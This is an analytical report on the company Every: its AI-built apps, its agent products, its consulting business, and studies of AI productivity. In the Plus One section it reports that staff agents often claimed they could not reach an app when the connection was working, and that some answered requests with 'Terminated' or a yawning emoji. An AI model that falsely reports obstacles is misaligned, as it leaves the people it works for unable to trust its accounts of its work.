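Platformer's approach is more practical. Its founder, Casey Newton, is engaged to someone who works at Anthropic. Under Platformer's *Ethics policy*, he emails every new subscriber a link to his disclosure and includes the link in each edition. He also mentioned the relationship at the start of his interview with Shipper. Every could similarly open each Vibe Check with two sentences stating when the lab provided the model and whether the lab supplies credits to Every's subscribers.

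## How a small staff builds software with AI agents

Every's software, like its Vibe Checks, tends to start with someone on the staff trying AI on their own work. If the resulting tool catches on with colleagues, Every releases it to subscribers and puts one person, called a general manager, in charge of it. Shipper told Platformer that for a while Every had 12 or 15 people running six software products and a daily newsletter. He said one engineer with AI could serve real customers and learn from them whether a product deserved more staff.

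Spiral, the writing tool, has been through this process several times. It began as an article by Shipper, and in the summer of 2024 Every turned the idea into an app for repetitive writing jobs. That November, Danny Aziz left a $200,000-a-year job to become its general manager, and Every released a new version. According to Every's *How We Incubate and Launch New Products With AI* (2024), the company had fewer than ten full-time employees at the time, and sceptics had told Shipper that the hardest part would be finding talented people to run the products.

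In 2025 a single engineer rebuilt Spiral again in a few months. Every's *Introducing Spiral v3* said this would have taken a team in earlier years, and that everyone at Every used the new version daily. Subscribers seem to have been less keen. Every counted 30,234 Spiral drafts in 2025. If that covers the whole year, it is about 83 a day, which is few for a subscription with thousands of paying members. Testing on colleagues is quick and inexpensive, but unlike many subscribers, most of Every's staff write as part of their job.

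### Compound engineering

AI now writes essentially all of Every's code, so a general manager's work is mostly deciding what to build and checking the result. Kieran Klaassen, who runs the email app Cora, turned his own way of doing this into the method Every calls compound engineering. It has four steps, and Every gives the share of effort for the first three:

1. Plan (40%). The engineer and an agent work out what to change and how, using notes from earlier tasks.
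2. Work (20%). The agent writes the code.
3. Review (40%). Agents check the code against the team's standards and suggest improvements.
4. Compound. An agent summarises what the task taught and adds it to the notes.

Suppose an agent adds a search box to an email app, and the review shows that every keystroke sends a request to the server, which makes the app slow. The agent changes the code to wait until the user stops typing. On an ordinary project, the engineer might forget this six months later. Under Klaassen's method, the agent writes it down, so the next plan for a search box includes the wait.

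*Learning from Every's Compound Engineering*, an outside engineer's analysis, compares the notes to a wiki and treats the link between them and the next plan as the most important part of the method. The other steps are more familiar. Most people who code with agents already do some review, and how well an agent carries out a plan depends more on the quality of the existing code and its automated tests than on the agent.

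In Klaassen's own example, 13 specialised agents reviewed a proposed change at the same time and got through more than 1,000 lines of code in 27 files in 15 minutes. A careful engineer would probably need hours. But Every's summary of Klaassen's article gives only the speed, and he would also have to count the faults that still reached users to know whether the reviews were any good. Thirteen agents that run on the same model may also miss the same faults, so they aren't equivalent to 13 independent reviewers.

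The notes also have to be kept up to date. A lesson from last year's version of the app can be wrong for the current one, and an agent that reads it will repeat the old solution. Every could test whether the method compounds by tracking how often the same mistake comes back, but it has published no such figure.

### The copy-editing agent

Every has applied the same idea to copy editing. Shipper says Kate Lee, the editor in chief, has the best copy-editing taste in the company. As Every grew, she had to check launch emails and landing pages as well as articles, on top of her other duties. Shipper had been trying to automate this work since GPT-3, and told Platformer in August 2026 that it had "just started to work."

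Editing is hard to automate because editors can't write down everything they know. In Every's newsletter in March, Willie Williams, the company's head of platform, wrote that the instincts of one of its editors come from hundreds of past edits, and that she couldn't list them all on request.

Shipper therefore collected 30,000 of Lee's edits and used them to make a prompt, the written instructions that a model reads before it starts a task. Then he tested the prompt on her old documents. In a test like this, the agent edits an old draft as if it were new, and its changes can be compared with Lee's. If she always cut a certain phrase and the agent left it in, Shipper could adjust the prompt, run the test again and keep the adjustment if the agent's edits matched hers more closely.

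Anyone at Every can now tag the agent in Slack and ask for a "Kate copy edit" of an article or landing page. The agent opens the Google Doc and suggests changes, as a human editor would. If Lee makes further edits, the agent records what it missed and uses those notes next time.

Shipper gave no error rate and no examples of bad edits. He said only that the agent isn't perfect, and that copy editing follows rules but is still too complicated to automate fully. Lee still finds things to correct after the agent has finished, which is the main sign of its limits. Shipper also said it learns from edits it missed, but he didn't mention edits it shouldn't have made, which can do more harm because a writer in a hurry may accept every suggestion.

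The tests on old documents probably make the agent look better than it is. As Shipper described it, he built the prompt from Lee's past edits and then tested it on all of the same documents. A prompt can score well on such a test by capturing quirks of those particular articles. Setting aside a tenth of the documents, and never using them to improve the prompt, would have given a fairer result. Lee's corrections to new articles provide a fair test, but only for the articles she reads. The agent is meant to save her time, so she will presumably read fewer articles as it improves, which will leave fewer corrections for improving it further.

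### Plus One and the Every Agent

Shipper called the agent that does these copy edits "the Every Agent," which is also the name of a product for subscribers. It probably developed from an earlier product, Plus One.

Plus One came out of a staff retreat in Panama, where Williams and Brandon Gell, now the chief operating officer, started experimenting with OpenClaw. OpenClaw is open-source software that gives an AI model the tools and permissions to work as an agent around the clock. Within about two months, according to Every's *Transcript* of a podcast about the experiment, OpenClaw had changed how the whole company worked. Each employee had a named agent. Katie Parrott's agent, Margot, took an event transcript through Parrott's whole writing process, from first draft to style review. Austin Tedesco's agent, Montaigne, produced scorecards for marketing campaigns and, in Every's description,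 more or less ran the growth department with him.

On 26 March 2026 Every began offering these agents to subscribers as Plus One. OpenClaw normally takes a lot of technical work to set up and needs a computer that is always on. Every did the setup, ran each agent on its own virtual server and connected it to Every's apps, so subscribers could get an assistant in Slack with one click. It admitted 20 people a week from a waiting list because, according to its launch post, the agents were expensive to run. For example, a server that cost $10 a month would use up $120 of a $288 annual subscription.

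Shipper wrote in that post that Every "would never go back" to working without agents. Seven weeks later, *We Gave Every Employee an AI Agent* (Gell and Williams, 2026) was much less positive. A few weeks after Every started using Plus One internally, the frustration the agents caused had outweighed the work they saved. They often reported that they couldn't reach an app when the connection was working. Some answered requests with the word "Terminated" or a yawning emoji. After months of silence, Gell's agent interrupted a Slack discussion of a competitor's marketing and explained that it was "inevitable, apparently."

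Gell and Williams partly blamed OpenClaw, which changed quickly and whose updates often caused new faults while fixing old ones. They also blamed having each employee maintain their own agent. People who like tinkering enjoyed this, but most just wanted the work done. If ten employees each have an agent that analyses sales figures, an improvement has to be made ten times, and when one of them leaves, the company loses what that agent has learned. With a single shared agent, the company makes each improvement once and keeps that knowledge when someone leaves.

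They therefore planned a second version, in which a team shares agents with defined jobs. Every already had one such agent. At the end of each week, it reads customer support tickets, looks for signs that a product is failing, traces the likely cause in the code, files a report and alerts the right person in Slack. Gell and Williams hadn't settled who should maintain a shared agent, or what each employee should be able to access through it. The second question matters because an agent that can read the finance team's files might reveal them to anyone in the channel.

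There is strong circumstantial evidence that the Every Agent is this second version under a new name. In August, Every's home page still offered Plus One as a personal agent, but Shipper was already calling a shared agent the Every Agent. By mid-November, the plans page listed the Every Agent but not Plus One. An index of company news on Every's website describes the Every Agent as "an agentic coworker in Slack" meant to convert a whole company to AI, which matches what Gell and Williams had planned.

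Plus One also shows how Every's method of choosing products can go wrong. Colleagues had adopted the agents, some with great enthusiasm, so Plus One passed the usual test. But a staff full of tinkerers will put up with a product that needs constant repair. Every found the problem within two months and published it, and few customers were affected because of the waiting list. At 20 people a week, about 140 would have received a Plus One by then.

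### What happened to the four apps of 2025

In September 2025 Every had four apps: Cora for email, Sparkle for organising files, Spiral for writing and Monologue for dictation. By November 2026 Monologue was the only one of the four still listed on Every's plans page.

| App | Use in 2025 | Last major change before November 2026 | On the November plans page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 31.6 million emails processed | Rebuilt as a full email app, in early testing from June | No |
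| Sparkle | 35.7 million files organised | Rebuilt and relaunched in April | No |
| Spiral | 30,234 drafts | Version 4.0, which AI agents can operate | No |
| Monologue | 60.7 million words dictated | Notes for recording meetings, April | Yes |

All four were still on the home page in August, so the change came within about three months. Every doesn't seem to have announced closing any of them or explained why it removed them from the page. At least two were probably still running in the autumn, because the All Access plan lifts the usage limits on Every's writing and email apps.

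The most likely reason is that agents took over the apps' role. At a demonstration in March, Every showed that an agent could search a subscriber's inbox through Cora, draft in their style through Spiral and organise files through Sparkle. Every's *Spiral 4.0 Goes Agent-native* explained that people increasingly do all their computer work through Claude and Codex, so Spiral had to be usable from there. A subscriber whose agent operates an app may never open it, which makes the app hard to advertise as a separate benefit. A dictation app is different because the user still has to speak to it.

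How much people used each product probably mattered as well. By March people were dictating 2 million words a day to Monologue, enough to match its total for 2025 in about a month. But Shipper reported in *Cora Is Out of Beta* in 2025 that 80% of Cora's users said it had changed their lives and 20% hated it. Every had also come close to spending six figures on the AI models behind Cora before it cut the cost tenfold. In August 2026 it advertised Cora at $15 a month, so it may have decided that a full email app would do better as a separate purchase.

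Quality was apparently not Spiral's problem. Every tests each draft by mixing it with real samples of the user's writing and asking an AI model to pick out the generated one. The model failed to identify Spiral's drafts 87% of the time. This is less impressive if each test includes many texts, since a random guess among five would miss the generated one 80% of the time. Still, it suggests that the model could not reliably identify Spiral's writing.

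Some of Every's projects leave the company, as Lex did. In October 2025 Every announced that Good Start Labs, a startup it had incubated, had raised $3.6 million from investors including General Catalyst and Inovia to teach AI models to play games. Every itself had raised less than $2 million by then. Earlier that year, Every had drawn 50,000 live viewers by having AI models compete in a version of the strategy game Diplomacy. A company that trains AI on games has little to offer a newsletter subscriber and may need a lot of capital, so it made sense to keep it outside the bundle. Every would profit through whatever stake it kept, but the size of that stake isn't public.

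### When an AI lab releases the same feature

Every builds on models from companies that also sell software, a danger Shipper saw early. In June 2023, he argued that building on LangChain, a popular toolkit for AI developers, was "building on sand." OpenAI and Anthropic later added many of LangChain's features to their own products.

Three years later Every had the same problem. Lee's *Built on Moving Ground* introduced a week of articles about it in June 2026. On 12 June, after a US government ban, Anthropic had switched off Fable 5, the best coding model Every had used, for all its customers. Every had no warning and no time to move its work to another model. By early July, when Every published its Sonnet 5 review, it was recommending Fable again, so the interruption was short. Parrott advised readers to save their sessions and find out which of their tasks had needed such a strong model.

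In a more typical example from the same week, Nityesh Agarwal, an engineer at Every, had spent weeks working around Claude's limitations for Claudie, the company's AI project manager. Anthropic then released "dynamic workflows," which let its coding agent write its own plan and direct several other agents through a long task. The release made Agarwal's workarounds obsolete overnight. Because Claudie was an internal tool, Every lost only some of an engineer's time, but a company selling those workarounds would have lost its product.

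The Every Agent is more exposed to competition from the AI labs. In May, Gell and Williams welcomed the labs' move into hosting agents because it freed Every to work on skills, permissions and the knowledge a team shares. They were considering Anthropic's hosting service most seriously. Less than six weeks later, on 23 June, Anthropic launched its own agent for teams in Slack. Montti (2026), in *Anthropic's @Claude Enters Workplace As A Slack Channel Coworker*, reported that the agent remembers conversations in the channel and takes on work there. A company that already pays for Claude may see little reason to add a second agent from a small publisher.

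Slack itself followed in August with Slack Code, which lets teams and agents write and review software in one channel. *Slack Code puts Claude and ChatGPT in the same channel* (Constantin, 2026) listed Claude, ChatGPT, Devin and Copilot as founding partners. Competition also comes from outside the labs. Agarwal had written his own program to direct his agents from Slack, and in July the payments company Block released Buzz, a product built on similar ideas. Every's *What If Slack Was Your AI Command Center* pointed out the resemblance.

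When Casey Newton of Platformer asked about this risk, Shipper said, "I don't have an answer to it," but he offered a partial one. He compared the labs to oven makers, who don't necessarily know how to make a soufflé, though he conceded that they sometimes decide to make one. Every therefore has to build something good and be "willing to throw it out every three to six months" as the models change.

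In practice Every has usually kept its apps for longer. Eleven months passed between the Spiral that Aziz launched and the next full version, and Cora had been public for a year when its replacement entered testing. Plus One lasted less than two months before Every announced a new design. A short life limits what Every can afford to spend on a product. If a general manager costs $200,000 a year, six months of work costs $100,000 before any spending on AI models. To cover that, the product would have to attract or keep about 350 subscribers for a year at $288 each. That is feasible for a product run by one person, given Every's 130,000 free readers, but a team of five would need about 1,700 subscribers.

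### Whether the bundle is harder to copy

Shipper's long-term defence is the bundle, which he argued in the second master plan is harder to copy than any single app. Every's own staff have shown that he is right about single apps being easy to copy. Naveen Naidu, who runs Monologue, took two hours to build an app for saving articles. Shipper built Proof, a document editor that tracks which words a person wrote and which an AI wrote, without writing any code, according to Every (2026). A competitor could build apps this way too, but could not quickly reproduce six years of essays and a list of 130,000 readers.

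However, a competitor could lead subscribers to cancel the bundle without copying Every's essays, audience or brand. A reader might value Every's writing at $200 a year and Monologue at $120. Together they are worth $320 to that reader, so $288 is a good price. If Apple or OpenAI gave away equally good dictation, Monologue would be worth nothing extra to the reader, who would then be paying $288 for $200 of writing and would probably cancel.

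Every also gives away part of the bundle. It has published the Compound Engineering plugin as open-source software, and by early 2026 more than 7,500 people had bookmarked it on GitHub, the code-sharing site. Subscribers still get the courses that explain how to use it. The plugin helps Every mainly by making the company better known among programmers.

Shipper expected the bundle to become stronger as the apps shared information. In 2025 he planned a common memory, so that Spiral could write a post about a newsletter someone had read in Cora, and Sparkle could give Monologue the names in a user's files. A rival with a single app couldn't offer this. But the shared memory required people to use several of Every's apps, and three of these four are no longer on the plans page. The Every Agent could collect the same kind of knowledge from a team's Slack, but so could the agent from Anthropic,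 which also makes the model.

The writing, the reviews and the audience are therefore harder to replace than the software in the bundle. Many current subscribers joined when Every was advertising four apps. If most of them renew over the next year at the same price for fewer apps, the apps were probably never the main reason they paid.

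## What Every sells to companies that want to use AI

Besides its articles and apps, Every sells consulting to companies. It began with a few clients in mid-2024, and by February 2026 it had worked closely with nearly two dozen organisations, including the New York Times, the mental health company Headway and the hedge fund Walleye Capital. Natalia Quintero, who runs the consulting business, announced in *The Next Chapter of Every Consulting* (2026) that it would now concentrate on finance and technology firms, which have plenty of data and a lot to gain.

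In his original pitch, Shipper estimated from impressions rather than survey data that about 10% of the people in any company use AI, another 10% are firmly against it, and the rest would use it but mainly want to get their work done. He argued that this last group is stuck because anyone who tries a new tool and fails falls behind schedule. When Every opened the service to all companies, it wrote that the working groups companies set up to fix this achieve little because AI is nobody's full-time job.

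### From the first meeting to the handover

An engagement can be a half-day session for executives or a project lasting several months. Longer projects also start with the executives, because Every believes a company will use AI only as much as its leaders do. Every then interviews employees and maps their work task by task.

The next job is to choose what to automate. In *Every Answers Your AI Questions*, Quintero and Mike Taylor, Every's head of evals (tests of AI systems), recommend tasks that come up every week, have a known output and are quick for a person to check, such as meeting preparation or first drafts of marketing copy. The best place to start may be a less prestigious department. At one fast-growing hedge fund, Every found the largest gains in compliance, recruiting and administration, because delays there were holding back the investors.

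Much of the building is writing "skills", sets of instructions and examples that an AI agent loads for a particular job. Quintero suggests starting with a detailed job description, as if for a smart intern. Pasting it into ChatGPT is the first of her four levels of AI use. At the second level, the user adds examples and saves the result as a custom chatbot. At the third, it becomes a skill for Claude, and at the fourth, an agent runs it on a schedule. Quintero says most companies are still at the first level, and the rare ones at the fourth tend to be small and not subject to the compliance rules that large firms must follow.

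In training sessions, employees build something from their own work, such as a memo or a checklist. Every also picks "champions", employees who keep improving the tools and teach their colleagues. *An Executive's Guide to Implementing AI*, published by Every, recommends giving champions at least two protected days a month. The guide counts an automation as finished when it works 90% to 95% of the time. At 95%, a tool that handles 100 invoices a week gets five wrong, so the guide also calls for human review and a named owner.

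At the handover, the client should get the skill files, the tests, a record of decisions and a colleague who can change the tools. Quintero and Taylor advise rerunning the tests whenever the model changes and tracking how many people use each skill.

In February, Every listed building tools as a step before training. By May, its *Transform Your Company With AI* page no longer listed building as a separate step, and Every instead offered to support the client's champions as they built tools themselves. This takes less of Every's time and leaves the client more capable, but it also gives a successful client less reason to come back. On the same page, the chief executive of Consumer Affairs praises Every for giving his staff the knowledge to keep building "without them".

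### A private equity firm's investment memos

Every's most detailed example is a private equity firm that had collected more than ten years of material on its investment ideas. Its investors spent a lot of time searching this material when assessing a new opportunity. A partner named Jonathan met with each investor and worked with Every's consultants to list all the investors' tasks, from research to managing the companies they owned. The team then connected the firm's data to ChatGPT and wrote a series of prompts. According to Every (2026), the system produced a solid draft of an investment memo in 30 minutes, down from three weeks.

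The two times probably measure different things. Three weeks sounds like the time from start to finish, when an investor would also have been doing other work, and the 30-minute draft still needs checking. Suppose a memo used to take 60 hours of work, and an investor now spends nine and a half hours checking and rewriting the draft. The firm would save 50 hours per memo, the same saving Quintero reports for an unnamed investment firm. At 20 memos a year, it would save 1,000 hours, or about half of a full-time job. If the project took 300 hours of everyone's time, the firm would save that much time after six memos.

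The savings depend heavily on how long the checking takes. If it took 40 hours because the investor had to trace every number back to its source, the firm would save only about 20 hours per memo and need about 15 memos to recover the cost. Every doesn't report how long the checking takes or how the new memos compare with the old ones. The firm wouldn't know for years whether the new memos led to better investments.

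Quintero credits much of the success to having someone inside the firm who understood both the technology and the people. The executive guide says readers don't need "a full workflow mapping exercise" and can start with one task. That is reasonable advice for a beginner, but Every's best published result came from doing the full exercise.

### Who counted the "hundreds of hours"

The subtitle of Quintero's February article says Every has helped finance and technology companies save "hundreds of hours". The article doesn't say who counted them, over what period or what they were compared with.

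The subtitle's claim is easy to believe as a total, since four memos at 50 hours each would be enough. Quintero reports that a 70-person recruiting firm saves five to ten hours per recruiter per week. If 50 of its employees are recruiters, that is 250 to 500 hours a week from one client. The subtitle therefore either greatly understates the savings or is based on a much stricter count than the article's examples.

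The examples matter more, and they have the same gap. Ten hours is a quarter of a normal working week. Quintero doesn't say whether the firm's recruiters guessed how much time AI saves or kept a log before and after, and the two methods might give very different answers. Her advice to executives is stricter. She and Taylor tell them that, before introducing AI, they should record how long a task takes, its quality, its cost and its common errors. "Otherwise you're just trusting vibes," they write. Every could apply this to the memos by logging the hours spent on ten old ones and ten new ones, including corrections, and asking a partner to grade all 20 without knowing which were which.

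Will England, the chief executive of Walleye Capital, made AI use mandatory for his 400 employees and told them that ChatGPT instantly makes a person 20% smarter. In Every's *At This $10 Billion Hedge Fund, Using AI Just Became Mandatory*, he says that drafting a memo used to take him five hours and can now take as little as 15 minutes. Every's podcast, AI & I, reported that 75% of the staff were using ChatGPT daily, but because England required them to use AI, that figure mostly shows compliance. England also invested in Every's May 2025 funding round, so he has a financial interest in its success. Quintero's article names Walleye as a client without mentioning his investment, although Every promises in its editorial policy to disclose when its investors appear in its coverage.

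Every also states on its sales page that its clients manage more than $175 billion. This figure measures the clients' size, so one very large fund could account for most of it, even if Every had run only a single half-day session for that fund.

### Consulting income and the need for staff

In September 2025, Every expected consulting to bring in $1 million to $2 million that year and said it was booked through the first quarter of 2026. In December, Shipper called consulting a seven-figure business, which is consistent with that forecast. If about 20 clients paid Every in 2025, they spent an average of $50,000 to $100,000 each, about what 170 to 350 annual subscribers pay.

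Every doesn't appear to have published a newer consulting figure. The $1 million difference between the ARR and overall revenue that Every reported in February 2026 doesn't measure consulting income, because overall revenue normally covers a past period, when Every had fewer subscribers. If subscriptions brought in about $1.2 million of the $3 million total, the other $1.8 million came from consulting, events and sponsorship. Adding $1.8 million to the estimated subscription revenue for November would put the $110 million valuation at about 20 to 24 times total revenue, compared with 24 to 28 times if the amount added were $1 million.

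Consulting is harder to expand than a subscription because each new client takes up someone's time. If two consultants can handle eight projects a year at $75,000 each, they bring in $600,000 and, at an assumed $200,000 per person, cost Every $400,000. To double that income, Every would have to hire and train two more. About 2,100 new subscribers at $288 each would also bring in $600,000. They would add some costs for customer support and AI models, but Every wouldn't need more writers because all subscribers read the same essays.

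In September 2026, Every's *Our Team* page listed 33 people. Three had titles in consulting or client engagement, although engineers and trainers also work on client projects. Brooker Belcourt, who had led the finance practice in February, was no longer listed. With so few consultants, Every may be booked months ahead as much because of limited capacity as because of high demand.

AI can reduce the number of people needed. Quintero says Claudie, the AI project manager she built with Nityesh Agarwal, cut her weekly project management from 15 hours to one. They started work on it at 6 a.m. every day and scrapped three versions that were 85% finished. If building Claudie took each of them 80 hours, they would recover the time in about 11 weeks. But Claudie handles tasks such as weekly updates and checking data, and someone still has to persuade a sceptical fund manager to try the tools.

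### Every Teams, courses and conferences

Every aims to reach companies with Every Teams, without sending consultants to each one. It was already advertising the product in August 2025, before the funding round, as one subscription that gave a whole organisation the same articles and four apps, so that "the intern learns what the VP knows". The version Every is now raising money for would add team training.

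Such a subscription could also keep consulting clients paying after a project ends. Quintero wrote in February that the prompting lessons Every had taught a year earlier already felt "ancient", so a client trained in 2025 would need to learn about agents in 2026. Every hasn't published a price for Teams. At the individual rate of $288 a year, seats for every employee at a company of Walleye's size would cost about $115,000 a year, more than the average consulting client seems to have paid in 2025. About 95 such companies would supply the 38,000 subscribers needed to justify the valuation at ten times subscription revenue. But large buyers usually get discounts, and many would not buy a seat for every employee.

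The harder problem is that Every's training may work because it is customised. Early clients gave it an average "net promoter score" above 70, which is very high. The score is the percentage of people who would strongly recommend something minus the percentage who wouldn't. Clients told Every they rated it highly because it designed each session for the team in the room. In *I Talked to More Than 100 Companies About AI*, Quintero (2025) also argued that AI skills don't spread through a company the way ordinary software does. If one person organises a team's tasks in Asana, a project management program, everyone benefits. But one person's prompts reflect their own job and habits, so colleagues can't simply adopt them. A standard course for 100 companies would face the same difficulty.

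Live events are a compromise between articles and consulting. An instructor can teach 400 people as easily as 40, and attendees can practise on their own work, but the instructor can't study each person's job first. Every's classes include a one-day workshop called Claude Code 101, where people who have never used the tool build a complete app, and a March 2026 session on using Claude Code to analyse company earnings.

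Events also bring in customers for both businesses. Every (2026) made Quintero and Belcourt's February webinar about consulting free for subscribers and offered everyone else a $288 ticket that included a year's subscription. Her session with Taylor in June drew 400 executives. If four of them hired Every at the 2025 average, they would pay it a total of $200,000 to $400,000. The Thesis: 2027 conference, about the future of work after automation, gave Every another chance to meet such buyers.

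### Other sellers of AI training

Every is small compared with others in this market. The London company Multiverse raised $70 million, four times Every's round, in May 2026 to sell AI training across Europe. Stanciuc also reports that a US effort to retrain workers, backed by OpenAI, Anthropic and others, has raised more than $500 million, nearly 30 times Every's round. The retraining programme isn't necessarily a direct competitor. If it offers free courses to individuals, it would compete more with Every's classes than with its consulting.

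At the cheaper end, Codecademy sells companies self-paced courses that cover AI and says it has had more than 50 million learners. A manager who wants 500 employees to learn the basics could buy the courses without talking to a consultant.

The AI labs also compete with Every. OpenAI's *Identifying and scaling AI use cases* gives companies a method much like Every's, in which they find suitable tasks, teach employees the basic uses and choose the most valuable ones. OpenAI and Anthropic also send their own engineers to work with large customers. A lab can charge little for this because it earns money whenever the customer uses its models. Every's advantage is that it can work with whatever AI tools a client already has. One investment firm it advised runs more than 100 agents on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which neither lab would have much reason to recommend over its own product.

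### Whether McKinsey can do this work

Shipper's claim that McKinsey can't teach large companies to use AI is wrong if taken literally. McKinsey has owned an AI firm, QuantumBlack, since 2015, and in 2023 it gave its consultants an AI assistant called Lilli. EY, another large consultancy, presents its work for the air-conditioning company Daikin as a business transformation driven by AI. These examples don't show that consultancies do the work well, because consultancies choose their own success stories, but Every's evidence has the same weakness.

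A more modest version of the claim is plausible. People who use new AI tools every day will notice changes sooner, and a company of 35 can rewrite a course in a week. Forrester's *The Future Of AI Consulting Services Is Disruptively Bright* predicts that newcomers built around AI will push the major consultancies to change how they hire and organise their work.

However, Every's own account of why companies struggle strengthens the case for hiring a large consultancy. Quintero and Taylor blame unclear ownership, executives who don't understand the tools, and a failure to rethink how work is done. Apart from the tools, management consultants have dealt with these problems for decades. Every's executive guide supports its approach with a McKinsey survey of nearly 2,000 organisations, in which the 6% that got the most from AI were nearly three times as likely as the rest to have fundamentally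 redesigned their workflows.

Every's hiring also suggests that its consultants need industry experience as well as being AI-native. It chose Belcourt, who had worked at Goldman Sachs and Citadel, to start the finance practice. Its senior director of consulting, Ryan Wright, used to run a trading firm.

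## Whether AI makes teams more productive and what happens to jobs

Shipper claims that better models don't produce better work by themselves, so people need help using them. He also claims that automation creates more work for human experts. Both claims matter to anyone thinking of buying from Every. The company supports the first mostly with its own reports of hours its clients have saved, and the second with its own hiring. Independent researchers have tested both more carefully.

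The most reliable productivity studies are randomised trials, which randomly assign people to work with or without AI. A large difference between the groups is then probably due to the AI. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), laboratory trials isolate causes well but often lack realism, so trials in real workplaces are more useful here. Each trial also tested only the models available at the time, which were weaker than those Every's subscribers use now.

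### Experienced software developers

In an early 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools such as the code editor Cursor Pro. The programmers had expected AI to speed them up.

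METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The table shows METR's estimates and the range of values that fit the data.

| Developers | Tools | Effect of AI on time per task | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten who returned | Late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
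| 47 new recruits | Late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later ranges include zero, so we can't rule out from these results alone that AI made no difference. METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that benefited most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, which kept time savings of 90% out of the average.

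METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Those who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR calls the results "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement.

The first trial supports Shipper's claim, since skilled people with good tools got less done. The second is more awkward for Every because the developers who returned seem to have gone from slower to faster within a year, which better tools and ordinary practice could explain without a consultant's help.

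### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

Few of Every's clients are software companies, so a trial with office staff may be more relevant to them. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues) studied 791 Procter & Gamble employees between May and July 2024. Each employee spent a day developing an idea for their own business unit, such as a new product or package. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one researcher and one commercial employee, and some in each group used an AI tool built on GPT-4. Expert judges scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

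People working alone with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than people working alone without it. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average proposal written alone with AI was better than about 64% of those written alone without it. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. AI therefore helped a person working alone about as much as a colleague did. But the difference between pairs with AI and pairs without it was small enough to be due to chance. The trial therefore doesn't establish that AI improves the average work of people who already have a good partner, which is closer to what a team subscription is sold to do.

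AI also seems to have made people worse at choosing between their ideas. Each individual or pair came up with five ideas and developed one. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. The AI users' final proposals were still good because AI had improved all five ideas.

Everyone in the AI groups also received an hour's lesson in prompting and a list of recommended prompts. The other groups received neither, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the lesson.

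### Pay and hours in Denmark

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) examines whether such gains show up in whole jobs. The researchers surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots can do a lot of the work, including accounting, marketing and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

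Two years after that release, chatbots had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours, even for people who used them every day or reported large productivity gains. The estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction.

Earlier experiments had suggested larger effects. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found large productivity gains among customer support agents who had an AI assistant that predated ChatGPT, especially among the less experienced agents. Both results can be right, because an employer can keep the whole benefit of faster work without changing anyone's pay. Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't check for that because their data on company accounts stopped in 2022. Their data also end before most workplaces had AI agents that could carry out long tasks.

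### Why saved time may not become output

Suppose a team of analysts takes ten hours to write each client report. AI cuts the drafting to four hours, but checking the figures takes another two, and one draft in four contains a mistake that takes four hours to fix. The average report now takes seven hours, so the team saves three hours per report instead of six.

The team could now write 14 reports a week. But a compliance officer has to spend four hours approving each one, so in a 40-hour week the company can still send out only ten. The analysts have 30 hours to spare, and the company benefits only if they do something useful with that time or someone speeds up the approvals.

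*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a common mistake in which companies give employees AI tools and some tasks speed up, but the slowest step still sets the pace for everyone. Every's consultants seem to understand the problem, since at one hedge fund they found the largest gains in compliance, recruiting and administration.

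AI also creates new work. Among chatbot users in workplaces that had taken steps to support AI, Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 17% had taken on new tasks because of AI. Across the whole survey, about 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing AI output or making sure it followed the rules, and another 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace. Even among teachers who didn't use AI, one in ten reported new tasks, mostly dealing with students who did.

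Among Danish users, 85% put the time AI saved them into other tasks, but those tasks may be worth less than the ones AI sped up. In a May survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. One likely reason is that AI makes it quick to do things that weren't worth doing before, such as a fifth version of a chart.

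Even the lower figure may be too high. METR's staff, who knew that the programmers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. Every's client results depend on similar estimates unless someone recorded the hours.

### Whether training adds anything

Every sells training, so the most useful comparison would be between people who have AI and training and people who have only AI. Neither the developer trials nor the Procter & Gamble trial made that comparison.

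The Danish survey provides some evidence, although employers chose for themselves whether to train people. In workplaces that did nothing to support chatbots, 41% of workers had used one for work. The share was 69% where employers only offered training, 76% where they only encouraged chatbot use, and 93% where they did both and also paid for a company chatbot. But workers who were offered training without encouragement reported smaller benefits. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that this kind of training may be meant to prevent misuse. Employers that train people may also attract reluctant users who have less to gain.

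Encouraging employees costs a company almost nothing, so this is a mixed result for a business that sells training. But it supports Every's practice of starting with executives, who are in the best position to encourage everyone else.

Two trials published in 2026 gave every participant AI and varied only the instruction. The first, *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026), studied 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap at a one-day training event. The researchers work for Microsoft, and all participants used its Copilot assistant.

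One exercise tested training much like Every's. Half the employees had a standard lesson on Copilot's features. The others learned to treat AI as a "thought partner" and as a smart intern, a comparison Quintero also uses. Everyone then wrote a response to concerns about AI at the company. The thought-partner group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the standard group 17.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

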